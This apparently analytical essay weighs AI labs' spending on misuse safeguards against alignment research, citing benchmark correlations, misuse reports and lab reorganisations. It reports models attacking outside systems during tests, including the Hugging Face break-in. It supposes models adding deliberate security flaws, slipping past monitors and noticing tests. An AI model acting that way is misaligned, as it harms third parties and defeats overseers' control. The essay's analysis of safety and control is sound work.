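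Strauss and colleagues partly agree about misuse with critics who make the substitution charge. They write that companies' occasional disclosures about risk centre "almost exclusively on *malicious use*" and ignore profit-driven uses that may do as much harm. But they think this attention comes at the expense of ordinary users, so moving a lab's misuse staff to alignment, as those critics might want, would not satisfy them. The lawsuits over ChatGPT and suicide support their view, since a weapons filter would have made no difference in those cases.

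The two groups of critics rarely work together. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) examined 6,442 conference papers and found that 83.1 percent of collaborations stayed within either AI safety or AI ethics.

### Do safety scores just measure capability?

Ren and colleagues made Scholl's complaint measurable. If a safety score rises whenever a model becomes more capable, a lab can train a bigger model and announce progress on safety. They call this safetywashing even if no one intends to mislead, so their definition is broader than one that requires an intent to gain trust.

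They started with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, including mathematics, medical questions and common sense. They put the scores in a table, *B*, with a row for each model and a column for each test, and rescaled every column to have the same average and spread. Then they used principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the combination of columns along which the rows differ most. That combination, *PC*₁, accounted for about 71 percent of the variation among the models. The capability score of model *i* is

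(*B* · *PC*₁)ᵢ,

which is a weighted sum of its test results.

Next they compared the models' order on capability with their order on each safety benchmark, always scored so that higher meant safer. They used Spearman's correlation, which for *n* models without ties is

1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. If four models come in the same order on both lists except that the top two swap places, Σ*d*² is 2 and the correlation is 0.8, or 80 percent. A correlation of −100 percent would mean that the most capable model was the least safe, and so on down the list.

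For comparison, the tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another. Ren and colleagues treated any correlation below 40 percent as low.

| What the benchmark tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Whether people or AI judges prefer the model's answers (two benchmarks of "alignment") | 79% and 62% |
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
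| Hard questions used in research on supervising stronger AI | 78% and 89% |
| Avoiding social bias (three benchmarks) | −37%, 29% and 33% |
| Not telling users what they want to hear | −67% |
| Reading text written or altered to fool a model (three benchmarks) | 82%, 66% and 46% |
| Resisting jailbreaks (three kinds) | −31%, −43% and −28% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological, chemical and cyber weapons | −88%, −81% and −86% |

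About half of the safety benchmarks largely measured capability, but the ones closest to misuse did not. More capable models knew more that would help someone build a weapon and were, if anything, slightly easier to jailbreak. With only 26 models, a correlation weaker than about 39 percent in either direction could easily be chance, and only one of the three jailbreak results was stronger than that. But none of the three suggests that a lab could have made its models harder to jailbreak just by making them bigger.

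Scores on the tests with altered text did rise with capability, and Ren and colleagues group these tests with jailbreaks under "adversarial robustness". But they have little to do with misuse, since a model that misreads a sentence because of a typo has made a mistake without helping anyone commit a crime.

The form of safety-washing that Ren and colleagues measured fits misuse work poorly and fits what labs called alignment better, at least in 2024. This is a problem for critics who want labs to do less misuse work and more alignment, but it doesn't refute them. The two alignment benchmarks measured whether a model's answers were preferred, and neither tested for concealed aims. A low correlation with capability also doesn't make a benchmark good, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge. A jailbreak test could be independent of capability and still leave out the attacks that matter.

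Later tests of misuse safeguards give stronger evidence on this point. In an automated test, Anthropic compared the same model with and without its first classifiers, so greater capability can't explain the fall in successful attacks. Comparisons between different models are harder to interpret. OpenAI's Astra refused far more cyber jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol did, but it was also more capable.

Alignment scores may since have become linked to capability in another way. Coxon told Axios that models now recognise when they are being tested, and that this is "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". If more capable models are better at this, their scores may improve for that reason alone.

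### What an accuser has to show

To prove safety-washing, a critic has to show that a lab made a public claim, that the real effect was smaller than the claim implied, and that the lab gained from the difference. If Scholl's figures are right, Chevron's butterfly preserve meets the same three conditions, because the company advertised its care for nature, protected two acres, and got a better reputation than that justified.

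Conflation meets this standard on its face. A lab that presents a politeness filter as protection from catastrophe makes a misleading claim and stands to gain trust from it. The critic only has to find a lab that does this. Ren and colleagues offer a mild case, which falls far short of a claim to have prevented a catastrophe. Google DeepMind reported results on a set of bias questions as a measure of safety, although scores on those questions mostly follow capability and the test's creators had included the questions only for comparison.

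The charge of substitution needs more evidence, because building filters is not in itself a claim. To show safety-washing, a critic would need a statement implying that the filters also address misalignment. Anthropic's answer to Coxon comes close, but the company's boast about its safeguards may well be true, and it offered other things too. Evidence that filters had taken money from alignment research would show that the lab had its priorities wrong, which is a serious complaint but a different one from safety-washing.

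The objection that safeguards give developers licence to release models also needs evidence, but it can be a good objection even when nobody has been misled. In the dangerous valley, a developer could report every figure accurately and still launch a model that the public would be better off without. The return of Fable 5 shows that a safeguard can help a developer win permission to sell a model. To call that safety-washing, a critic would have to show that Anthropic exaggerated what its new classifier could do.

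## The defenders' case for spending on misuse

Defenders of spending on safeguards against misuse focus on what the work achieves rather than why labs pay for it. They argue that people are already misusing the models, that the same safeguards can help against misaligned models, that solving alignment would not end misuse, and that work that serves a company's interests is likely to stay funded.

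### People are already misusing the models

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that made some use of Claude before the company shut them down, between December 2025 and August 2026. A group that Anthropic links to Russian state espionage targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and stole over 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency. Suspected members of ShinyHunters, an extortion group, took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records. A studio in China ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude posed as human. In two weeks of April 2026, the studio's 4,700 fake personas talked to at least 25,000 people.

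Six cases concerned conventional weapons. In one, a group in Yemen used Claude to develop guidance software for a rocket. Five concerned biology, but Anthropic did not think they showed an imminent threat. It also searched 30 days of activity linked to adversarial states and found about 35 biological research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

In an earlier case, in September 2025, Anthropic detected a campaign by what it believes was a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group used Claude Code to attack about 30 companies and government agencies and got into a small number of them. Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, while people chose the targets and made perhaps four to six important decisions per attack. Claude also made mistakes, such as inventing login details.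 The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which used evidence published before December 2025, found no real cyberattack that an AI system had conducted from start to finish.

Anthropic picked its cases because they were notable or new, so they can't show how common misuse is. The company's totals don't measure this well either. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, but that covers violations of any of its rules, such as using Claude from a country where it isn't on sale. In the same six months it sent 15,079 reports of child sexual abuse material or exploitation to the US centre that collects them. In about 12,600 of these, software had matched a file to known abuse material, so most of the reports concern existing images rather than anything Claude made.

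The figures on hacking are more informative. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking in the year to March 2026. It leaves out banned accounts whose activity staff could not describe in enough detail. About two-thirds of the 832 had used Claude to develop malware, but only 54 had used it to move between computers inside a network they had broken into. The share rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33 percent in the first half of that period to 56 percent in the second, though better detection may explain part of the rise.

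Outsiders can check little of this. The National (2026) quoted an X user's complaint that Anthropic's claims "cannot be verified". That is fair, although Microsoft had published its own account of one of the Russian group's methods in July. One of the seven categories on Anthropic's list, distillation, concerns harm to its own business. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) reported that the company named Moonshot and DeepSeek among the Chinese labs it accuses of copying its models.

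The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, in which 2.2 percent, or about 350 people, said someone had generated intimate images of them without their consent. The report also concluded that AI systems at the time were not yet capable enough to escape human control. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the contrast between misuse as a present danger and loss of control as a future one is now weaker.

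A more serious objection is that determined people come back after they are banned. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that gave virologists covert access to Claude from countries where the company doesn't offer it. The operator was back within days, and later changed the platform to send biology questions to more permissive models.

Anthropic replies that safeguards still limit how much help such people get. It found that a researcher planning risky bird flu work used only its weakest models, because its classifiers block such research on the stronger ones. It estimates that those models gave mostly clerical help. It also found no misuse of Fable or any Mythos-class model in the period, apart from one case of distillation. This is encouraging, but Fable was available for only about two of the nine months.

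### Whether the safeguards also work against misaligned models

Defenders also argue that a lab which learns to stop criminals will be better prepared for a model that acts against its developer's wishes. The argument is most plausible for monitors that watch what an AI agent does. In the Chinese espionage campaign, Claude collected passwords because people were using it in an attack. In the hacking test that Anthropic described to investors, a model took over an outside system with a password it had found, though nobody had told it to attack that system. A monitor that detects an agent using stolen passwords could raise the alarm in both cases, because it works whether or not a person ordered the theft.

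Anthropic plans to use monitoring in this way. When it revised its scaling policy in February 2026, it set itself the goal of keeping central records of all its critical AI development and having AI search them for worrying behaviour by insiders, "both human and AI". That goal isn't evidence that the method works. Researchers could get good evidence by taking a monitor built to catch criminals and counting how many of a misaligned model's harmful actions it caught. OpenAI already monitors Astra's tool use for misaligned behaviour, so labs use similar methods against misuse and misalignment, but that doesn't show that practice at catching one has made them better at catching the other.

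Filters on user requests are much less likely to help when the model itself misbehaves. Suppose a user asks a model to tidy up some code, and the model deliberately adds a security flaw. The request contains nothing to block, and a classifier trained on questions about nerve agents would not detect the flaw. The remedies differ too. A lab can close a criminal's account and keep selling the model to everyone else, but if the model itself is the problem, the lab may have to withdraw it.

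The analogy also fails because a model may know more about the monitor than a customer does. If a monitor misses 5 percent of harmful actions, an outsider who picks three at random has a 1 in 8,000 chance of getting all three past it. A model that could tell which actions the monitor would miss could take only those, and the monitor would never catch it. Human attackers also look for weak spots, but they must do so from outside. Claude already does some of Anthropic's safety research, so a future version might help build the monitor.

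Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think training a model to resist pressure is promising, because it makes the model's behaviour more stable without giving anyone finer control over it. But they note that nobody could redirect a perfectly robust model, which would be dangerous if its developers had given it bad goals. If a model accepts correction, however, whoever controls it can turn it to new purposes, including terrible ones.

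Defenders can answer some of this by pointing to AI control, a line of research that assumes a model may be hostile and tries to limit the damage it can do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suggest that control methods might reduce the danger from misaligned models without making misuse easier, though they expect difficulties in practice. A lab that already has logs, fast monitors and staff who answer alarms at night would have less to build for AI control. It would still have to test these defenses against models trained or told to get around them, because a monitor's good record against criminals is little evidence of how it would do against the model it watches.

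### Why alignment would not end misuse

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that success at alignment could itself make misuse more dangerous. They are writing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that does every kind of intellectual work much better than people do. Their argument has four premises:

1. An AGI would pursue goals and would be powerful enough to dominate humanity.
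2. If its goals were not the ones its designers intended, it would probably seek power, because power helps with almost any goal. People could lose control of their future.
3. If it did what the people in charge of it wanted, they would have its power at their disposal, and some people would use that power to harm or rule over others.
4. People can carry out complicated plans with an AGI only if it reliably does what they want.

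Other things being equal, better alignment lowers the risk of an AI takeover and raises the risk of a catastrophe that people cause on purpose.

They don't think this follows from the meaning of "alignment", because it depends on whose goals the AGI serves and on what happens when people change their minds. If the AGI served the interests of everyone who matters morally, there would be nobody left to use it against. An AGI whose goals matched its users' goals only at the start would be a poor tool for a long criminal plan, but it might drift into misalignment.

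Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung therefore look at two families of methods that developers use to align models in practice. The first is learning from feedback, in which developers train a model on judgements about its answers. People make those judgements in reinforcement learning from human feedback, while another AI system makes them in constitutional AI, which is separate from Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. The second is representation engineering, in which developers alter a model's internal activity directly, for example to make it more honest.

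All these methods give whoever applies them more control over what a model does. Representation engineering can also make a model less honest, and the developers of constitutional AI acknowledged that it could make it easier to train "pernicious systems". Refusal training, which also relies on feedback, works against misuse, but a small amount of further training can undo it. What an attacker can do depends on their access to the model. Anyone who can use a model can try to jailbreak it, but retraining it requires access to fine-tuning, and representation engineering requires access to the model's internal activity, which usually only the developer has unless the model is open-weight.

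A case from Mali shows the same problem on a smaller scale. Anthropic found that one subscriber, probably a consultant, had used Claude to build a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service, covering about 25 million SIM cards. When the consultant wanted to remove the warrant requirement from one part of the system, Claude did the engineering. Claude was dangerous here because it did what its user wanted. Anthropic banned the account, but the platform was already in place and ran on other models.

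Critics could object that Claude was not well aligned in this case, since Anthropic counts cooperation with misuse as misalignment. By that wider definition, a well-aligned model would refuse to help criminals on its own, and alignment research would be the better investment because it would address both dangers.

Defenders reply partly that no lab has managed this. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung wrote in 2025 that there was "currently no solution in sight" to jailbreaks. A better reply is that good values are not enough, because the model often can't know who is asking. The same question about a virus can come from someone making a vaccine or someone making a weapon. Anthropic concluded from its biology cases that a classifier can't reliably tell these people apart in highly technical fields, and that it can safely offer such abilities only to customers it has vetted. This is a strong argument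 for verifying accounts and looking for patterns across many requests, whatever happens in alignment research.

The paper gives much less support to filters on customers' requests. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe misuse by an AI's own designers as "the most straightforward scenario", since they can retrain it as they like, perhaps under orders from a government. A filter that blocks customers' questions about pathogens does not prevent this. The paper recommends robustness, control methods and, above all, good governance. It also warns that companies gain from aligning models closely with paying users, even when this weakens measures against misuse.

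### Self-interest as a source of money

Defenders can accept that warning and still prefer safety work that makes commercial sense. A programme that depends on the founders' consciences may not survive their departure, whereas one that helps bring models to market has support in every department. Some add that when labs fund this work themselves, donors can spend their money elsewhere.

Labs also claim that one company's standards spread to its rivals. Anthropic says it wants its approach to be "exportable". It calls this process a "race to the top", in which companies are "incentivized to improve, rather than weaken, their models' safeguards". It hoped that policies like its own would become voluntary industry standards and then influence the law.

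Much of this happened. Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted "broadly similar frameworks" within a few months. GovAI counts 11 other companies with such frameworks, and says the frameworks were a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's rules. The order of events fits Anthropic's account, but it doesn't show how many companies would have written a framework anyway.

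Publishing a document is also easier than building a filter, so it is more impressive that the practice spread too. Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI each added protections to a new model in 2025 because of concern about biological or chemical weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

But Anthropic's standards did not produce joint action on the dangers themselves. The company had hoped that evidence of a model crossing one of its thresholds would persuade other labs and governments to act together, but in February 2026 it acknowledged that this mostly hadn't worked. Its tests could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold, which left it with "a weak external case" for asking others to act. For example, it had supported a long laboratory trial on biological risk, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such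 studies finished. It also complained that safety had yet to gain "meaningful traction at the federal level". When the federal government did intervene four months later, it imposed export controls on Anthropic's own models.

Critics can object that companies copy only what they can afford. Anthropic said it had put its protections against chemical and biological weapons in place alone and "at reasonable costs", but that stronger protections might be impossible without collective action. It has promised to make a significant effort to match any rival's more effective safeguards if it can do so at a similar cost. It also dropped its earlier commitment to pause, because it thought a lab that paused alone would fall behind less responsible ones.

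Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI disliked that change at first, but came to think that admitting the constraint was better than maintaining a promise the company wouldn't honour. They also point out that Anthropic did not weaken any protection already in place. This is a reasonable defence of the company, but it means accepting that competition limits what safeguards a company will fund out of self-interest.

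### What the motive predicts

A safeguard can work even if the lab funded it for selfish reasons. A landlord who fits smoke alarms only because the insurer insists protects the tenants as well as one who fits the same alarms out of kindness. To show that a filter is useless, a critic has to show that attacks get through it or that attackers lose nothing by going elsewhere, and neither depends on why the lab paid for the filter.

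Critics answer that a lab that funds safeguards out of self-interest can be expected to stop when further protection would cost it more than it gains, even if the public would still benefit. In the same way, the landlord will fit the alarms that the insurer checks but may leave the bad wiring behind the walls.

The February 2026 version of Anthropic's policy partly fits this prediction. It firmly commits Anthropic to keeping its existing weapons safeguards. But for models that could automate AI research, GovAI found that the policy commits Anthropic to pursuing goals from a published roadmap, which the company says are not hard commitments. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could have promised a minimum level of staffing or investment for these goals, which would have directly tested its willingness to pay.

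Self-interest can also affect whether a lab recognises a danger. Under its old policy, Anthropic would have had to adopt very expensive protections, or even pause, if it declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds. GovAI reports that, by Anthropic's own account, this gave the company an incentive not to do so.

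## Does misuse work get more money than alignment work?

It isn't clear whether AI labs spend more on misuse than on alignment, though measurable results, protected sales and government pressure could each explain why they would. No lab is known to publish a safety budget divided by type of risk, so outsiders have to infer the division from research papers, changes to teams and public promises. Up to mid-2024, the leading labs published more research about alignment than about misuse. Misuse work may still cost more in total, since much of it consists of screening traffic and vetting customers, which produces no papers.

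### Budgets that nobody publishes

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine AI companies on 37 indicators, none of which is a safety budget. Seven companies got a better grade for handling current harms than for "existential safety", which covers preparations for AI that could threaten humanity. Anthropic, for example, got a B- and a D+. The other two companies failed both. These grades measure how adequate the work is, so a lab could spend more on the harder problem and still get a worse grade for it. The categories also don't correspond to misuse and misalignment. Current harms include privacy and military use, and the index mentions Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, a misuse safeguard, as a constructive attempt at existential safety.

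Outside estimates divide spending differently. Epoch AI, a research group, used figures reported by The Information to estimate Anthropic's 2025 expenses at about $9.7 billion, including $4.1 billion for computing to develop models and $2.7 billion for computing to serve customers. A filter on customers' requests would probably count as part of serving customers, and an alignment experiment as part of developing models. Each would be a small part of its category.

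Even an itemised budget could mislead. Suppose a lab spends $2.7 billion a year running its models and screens every request. The screening would cost about $640 million at the 23.7 percent overhead of Anthropic's first classifiers, but $27 million at the 1 percent overhead of their successor. Switching to the successor would cut the lab's misuse budget by 96 percent, even though the lab would still be screening the same traffic.

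The largest public commitment isn't broken down by type of risk either. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit connected to OpenAI, has initially committed $25 billion to health and what it calls AI resilience. In March 2026 it promised to invest at least the first $1 billion within a year. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that AI resilience includes independent testing, industry standards and basic safety research, any of which could concern misuse, misalignment or both.

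### What three labs published up to 2024

The most useful count of the companies' safety papers is now more than two years old. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) covers 80 papers by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI that could help make AI less likely to cause large-scale harm through misuse or accidents. The papers appeared between January 2022 and July 2024. Delaney, Guest and Williams, who worked at a think tank called the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), found them by searching the companies' websites and a large archive of research papers. They put each paper in the one research area it fitted best.

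They also asked what a company would gain from each area, considering its reputation, the regulations it faced or expected, and whether the research would make its products more useful.

| Research area | Papers | What a company stands to gain or lose |
|---|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback in training | 31 | Much more helpful products and fewer offensive answers |
| Interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) | 19 | Little notice from customers, but help with hiring and possibly with future rules |
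| Robustness (reliable behaviour on unusual or hostile inputs) | 10 | Fewer embarrassments and access to higher-stakes markets |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Evidence for regulators and a chance to shape the tests |
| Tendencies to seek power | 3 | Little reputational benefit, and possibly less capable agents |
| Honest AI | 3 | More reliable products, if the research works |
| Safety by design (alternatives to today's training methods) | 2 | Little in the near term |
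| Unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge from a model) | 2 | Fewer leaks of personal data and help with privacy law |
| Deliberately misaligned models, built for study | 1 | A risk of alarming the public and inviting regulation |
| Safety of many AI systems interacting | 0 | Little, because blame for a failure is hard to assign |
| Controlling models that may be misaligned | 0 | Little publicity value |

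Delaney and colleagues didn't separate misuse from misalignment, but the papers can be roughly divided. Robustness, safety evaluations and unlearning are the areas closest to misuse, because they include resistance to jailbreaks, tests of whether models help with weapons, and the removal of dangerous knowledge. Together they account for 21 of the 80 papers, or 26 percent, compared with 31 papers for human feedback alone.

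The 26 percent is best treated as a rough upper limit on the share of papers about misuse, because robustness research also covers self-driving cars that meet an unfamiliar stop sign, and some evaluations test whether a model could evade human oversight. The share could still be higher, because training on human feedback also makes chatbots less likely to give advice on committing crimes, so some of the 31 papers may be partly about misuse. If the other 28 papers all count as alignment, misuse papers would outnumber alignment papers only if at least 20 of the 31 were mainly about misuse. That is unlikely, since much of this research is about how people can supervise models whose work they can't fully judge.

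Commercial incentives also favor some alignment work, and labs were already paying for it. OpenAI and DeepMind researchers helped develop training on human feedback as a safety technique, and it turned out to make chatbots far more pleasant to use. This was the largest area in the count and had the clearest commercial benefit. Within this area, Delaney and colleagues expected companies to prefer methods that were nearly ready to use over more speculative ones, such as having two AI systems debate while a person judges.

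Other alignment research could cost a lab money even if it succeeded. If a company deliberately builds a deceptive model and finds that its safety training doesn't remove the deception, it knows that its products may have the same problem. If one of those products later causes harm, a court may be more likely to find the company negligent. Research on power-seeking might lead a lab to make an agent safer by making it less persistent in pursuing its goals, but customers may be paying for that persistence.

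Interpretability fits the commercial explanation less well. It had the second-most papers, although customers would hardly notice the results. Anthropic wrote about two-thirds of those papers, and Delaney and colleagues suggest that the company's values and history may explain this better than general commercial incentives. They left values out of their analysis of incentives because they couldn't tell how a founder's concern about catastrophe would affect the choice between research areas.

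### Why unpublished work could reverse the result

Labs have a good reason not to publish some of their misuse research, because criminals could read it. Delaney and colleagues thought robustness research was especially likely to remain private for this reason, and that publishing interpretability research was relatively harmless. If labs held back only misuse research, they would need about 39 unpublished papers for misuse to have the larger total, or nearly two for every one they published. This is possible.

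Counting papers misses operational work, and this matters more than the missing papers. People who vet customers, read flagged conversations or respond to jailbreaks don't write papers about it. A hypothetical lab with 20 alignment researchers and 100 people doing this work could publish almost entirely on alignment while spending most of its safety payroll on misuse. Paper counts understate spending on misuse because misuse safeguards are a service that a lab has to keep running, while alignment research has more often ended in a paper.

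The count ended in July 2024, before Anthropic deployed Constitutional Classifiers and labs began releasing models with protections specifically against biological weapons. Spending on safeguards against misuse has probably grown a good deal since then, though spending on alignment may have grown too.

### Later counts

Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* extends the count to 2025, but covers safety research as a whole. Finke gathered 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index. A Google model then estimated, from the titles alone, how likely each one was to be about safety, making AI more capable or something else. Finke fitted a curve to these estimates to show how the safety share of each company's research had changed.

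The share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind and fell clearly at Anthropic. A reader pointed out that Anthropic publishes many alignment posts on a separate site that Finke had not searched, and Finke agreed that he would probably need to produce a second version. Another objected that labs publish little of their work on making their best models more capable, so nobody can calculate safety's true share from public research. Finke described the count as accurate but called its connection to what he wanted to know "dubious".

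The count also puts misuse work and alignment work in the same category, so a paper on filters counts the same as a paper on deceptive models. A lab could move its whole safety staff from one subject to the other without changing its score.

Anthropic's *Research* page lists 50 posts by its alignment team, 35 by its interpretability team and 39 by its Frontier Red Team, which tests what models are capable of. The red team's work is the closest of the three to misuse research, though not all of it concerns misuse. The page has no separate heading for safeguards, so the comparison is rough and has the same weakness as the older count. It shows that Anthropic publishes plenty of alignment research, but not how much the company spends on it.

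In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched technical documents from seven AI developers for words related to particular risks. They found that developers had been concerned about malicious use since the early models, and had given more attention to weapons and cyberattacks in the previous two years. Their explanations largely match the ones about measurability, sales and regulation, though they add that academics often follow the industry's choices. But they say these explanations rest heavily on their own perception. They also compared malicious use with harms such as addiction and the loss of skills, not with misalignment.

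### OpenAI's safety teams

OpenAI came close to publishing an alignment budget in July 2023, when it pledged 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team called Superalignment. The team was meant to work out within four years how to control AI much more intelligent than people, but it lasted about ten months. Jan Leike, who led it with Ilya Sutskever, said when he resigned in May 2024 that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that month that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests and never came close to providing the promised share.

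This is good evidence that a company can promise alignment researchers resources and then not deliver them, but it doesn't show that misuse work got those resources instead. Leike complained that safety had lost out to "shiny products", and a company can also take computing power from a misuse team for a product launch.

Some of the teams OpenAI closed later had less to do with alignment research than their names suggest. AGI Readiness, which closed in October 2024, advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for very capable AI. Mission Alignment, which closed in February 2026, was a small team that explained OpenAI's mission to its staff and the public. We can infer almost nothing from its closure about how much the company spends on preventing models from deceiving people.

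Reports conflict over whether OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks including biological weapons and cyberattacks. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) repeated a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July and assigned its subject areas to senior staff in other teams. OpenAI denied disbanding it and said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to its head of safety. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) then corrected its story, apologised, and said the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer led the team. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report when The Next Web updated its article on 18 August.

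In both accounts, specific people remain responsible for biology and cyber, so neither shows a cut in misuse work. The Next Web also reasonably argued that dividing up the work could help, because warnings sent to a central team can be filed and forgotten, while specialists who sit with engineers may get more done. But the main misuse team lost its leader after about five months, just as the company was preparing to sell shares, which would be surprising if misuse work were as safe from reorganisation as the commercial explanation suggests.

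OpenAI continued to do alignment research after its Superalignment team ended. In December 2025 it started a blog for this research, including work on training agents to report their own misbehaviour. Teams are easier to follow than budgets because journalists notice when a team closes, but its members may carry on with the same work under another manager.

### Whether misalignment now pays too

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems during internal tests. Hugging Face reported the attack to the police before it knew whose models were responsible, according to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026). The immediate damage was limited, but observers told Booth that this was the first real case of the loss of control researchers had long worried about. It was also the kind of visible, traceable harm that a company concerned about sales would want to prevent.

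OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (26 August 2026) describes the spending that followed the incident. The company was putting "significantly more" computing power into monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. It had moved staff to security, safety and alignment, and paused part of the training of its latest models. Its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold. OpenAI said this had required substantial engineering work and brought significant costs and delays, but it did not say how much it had spent.

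Some of the spending will continue. OpenAI monitors Astra's tool use in ordinary operation, and now also requires these monitors during any training or test in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. Severe alerts page staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm. OpenAI is also expanding training that rewards models for stopping safely when a task is impossible, and building exercises that teach them to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents.

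Before the incident, OpenAI used some of its strongest protections for customers but not for these internal tests. It later found that the ordinary ChatGPT setup could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack the surrounding systems in a test of this kind. Its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face.

This fits the view that labs protect what they sell first, but there are other explanations. OpenAI had weakened the safeguards partly to find out what the models could do. It was already monitoring many of its large training runs and most of its internal use of coding agents, so it hadn't ignored misalignment before the incident. An internal team had noticed some of the worrying behaviour in late May, but the leaders who responded to a related security problem in July didn't understand its significance, which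 more money for monitors would not by itself have fixed.

The incident also shows how hard it would be to sort the spending by risk. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company first saw the break-in mainly as a security issue and only later as the result of misaligned strategies for solving hard tasks. Isolating its test computers better would help against both intruders and misbehaving models. An accountant could reasonably record that cost as security, alignment or a misuse safeguard.

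The only large sum made public was one that Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, requested from OpenAI. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that he asked for $100 million worth of computing power to help build cyber defences. If OpenAI agreed, it would be spending the money in response to misalignment, but the defences would also protect people from criminals.

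In 2024, Delaney and colleagues predicted that companies would have more reason to study power-seeking once models began to show it. They were more doubtful about research on interactions between many AI systems, because it might be unclear which company to blame for a failure. At Hugging Face, all the agents belonged to OpenAI, so responsibility was easy to assign, and OpenAI has since started training its models to address this problem.

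The incident probably did not make every kind of alignment research easier to fund. In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks OpenAI recognises that it has a problem but wrongly believes the problem is "mostly prosaic". If he is right, money will go to monitors and better test environments because they would have prevented the last incident. A model that concealed its aims well enough to avoid causing incidents would create no similar pressure for funding. Critics who accuse labs of substituting misuse work for alignment work could then also accuse them of substituting one kind of alignment work for another.

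### Interpretability with a deadline

Interpretability had been the best example of a lab paying for alignment research whose benefits were distant and uncertain. In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding how neural networks work. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team now focuses more on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside some basic science.

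The multitask model of employment predicts this shift, since an employer can judge results that arrive next year more easily than progress towards a complete theory. But Lindsey gives reasons that would apply even without budget scrutiny. Claude has done things its developers didn't want, including attacks on real systems, and they need the team to find out why. Newer models can also solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so monitors that read this text may miss more. Tools that inspect a model's internal activity could catch some of what they miss.

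These are alignment problems, so the new priorities aren't a move from alignment to misuse. The team appears to have moved from research with distant benefits to research with more immediate benefits. A researcher who expects extremely capable AI within a few years might make the same choice without commercial pressure, because a complete theory in ten years would be too late.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had described a similar change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025). The team had turned from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models to solving problems that matter directly for making very advanced AI go well, and to measuring its progress by experiment. That two leading labs made the same move suggests that the cause isn't specific to Anthropic. It could be commercial pressure, but it could equally be disappointing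 progress with the ambitious approach at both labs.

### Whether outside money changes the total

Donors may waste their money if they fund safety work that labs would pay for anyway. One argument made after the Hugging Face incident is that the amount of safety work tends to return to an equilibrium. A lab does as much as its commercial interests justify, so when outsiders do some of the work, the lab has less reason to do the rest. Similarly, a space heater may not warm a room that has a thermostat, because the boiler does less.

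Suppose a lab wants 100 units of monitoring research, because further research would cost more than the incidents it would prevent. If a charity pays for 20 units that the lab can use, the lab pays for only 80, so the charity saves the lab money but the total is still 100. If only half of the charity's work replaces something the lab would have done, the total rises by 10. If the charity pays for research that no lab would fund, the total rises by 20.

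A second equilibrium involves public alarm. Incidents make companies and governments take AI risk more seriously and spend more on safety. Work that prevents a small incident also prevents that reaction, so it may add little in the long run. On this argument, preventing embarrassing but harmless failures could even be slightly bad, if a public failure would have led governments to act before models became powerful enough to take control. Guest and colleagues had made a similar suggestion about Microsoft's badly behaved Bing chatbot.

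The practical advice is to fund things that labs have little reason to pay for, such as ambitious alignment research, political advocacy and ways to check that countries are keeping to an AI treaty. Even on this argument, safety staff inside a lab can still do good, especially if they care more about the danger itself than about improving a score, and some labs may spend money on preventing catastrophe for reasons that aren't commercial.

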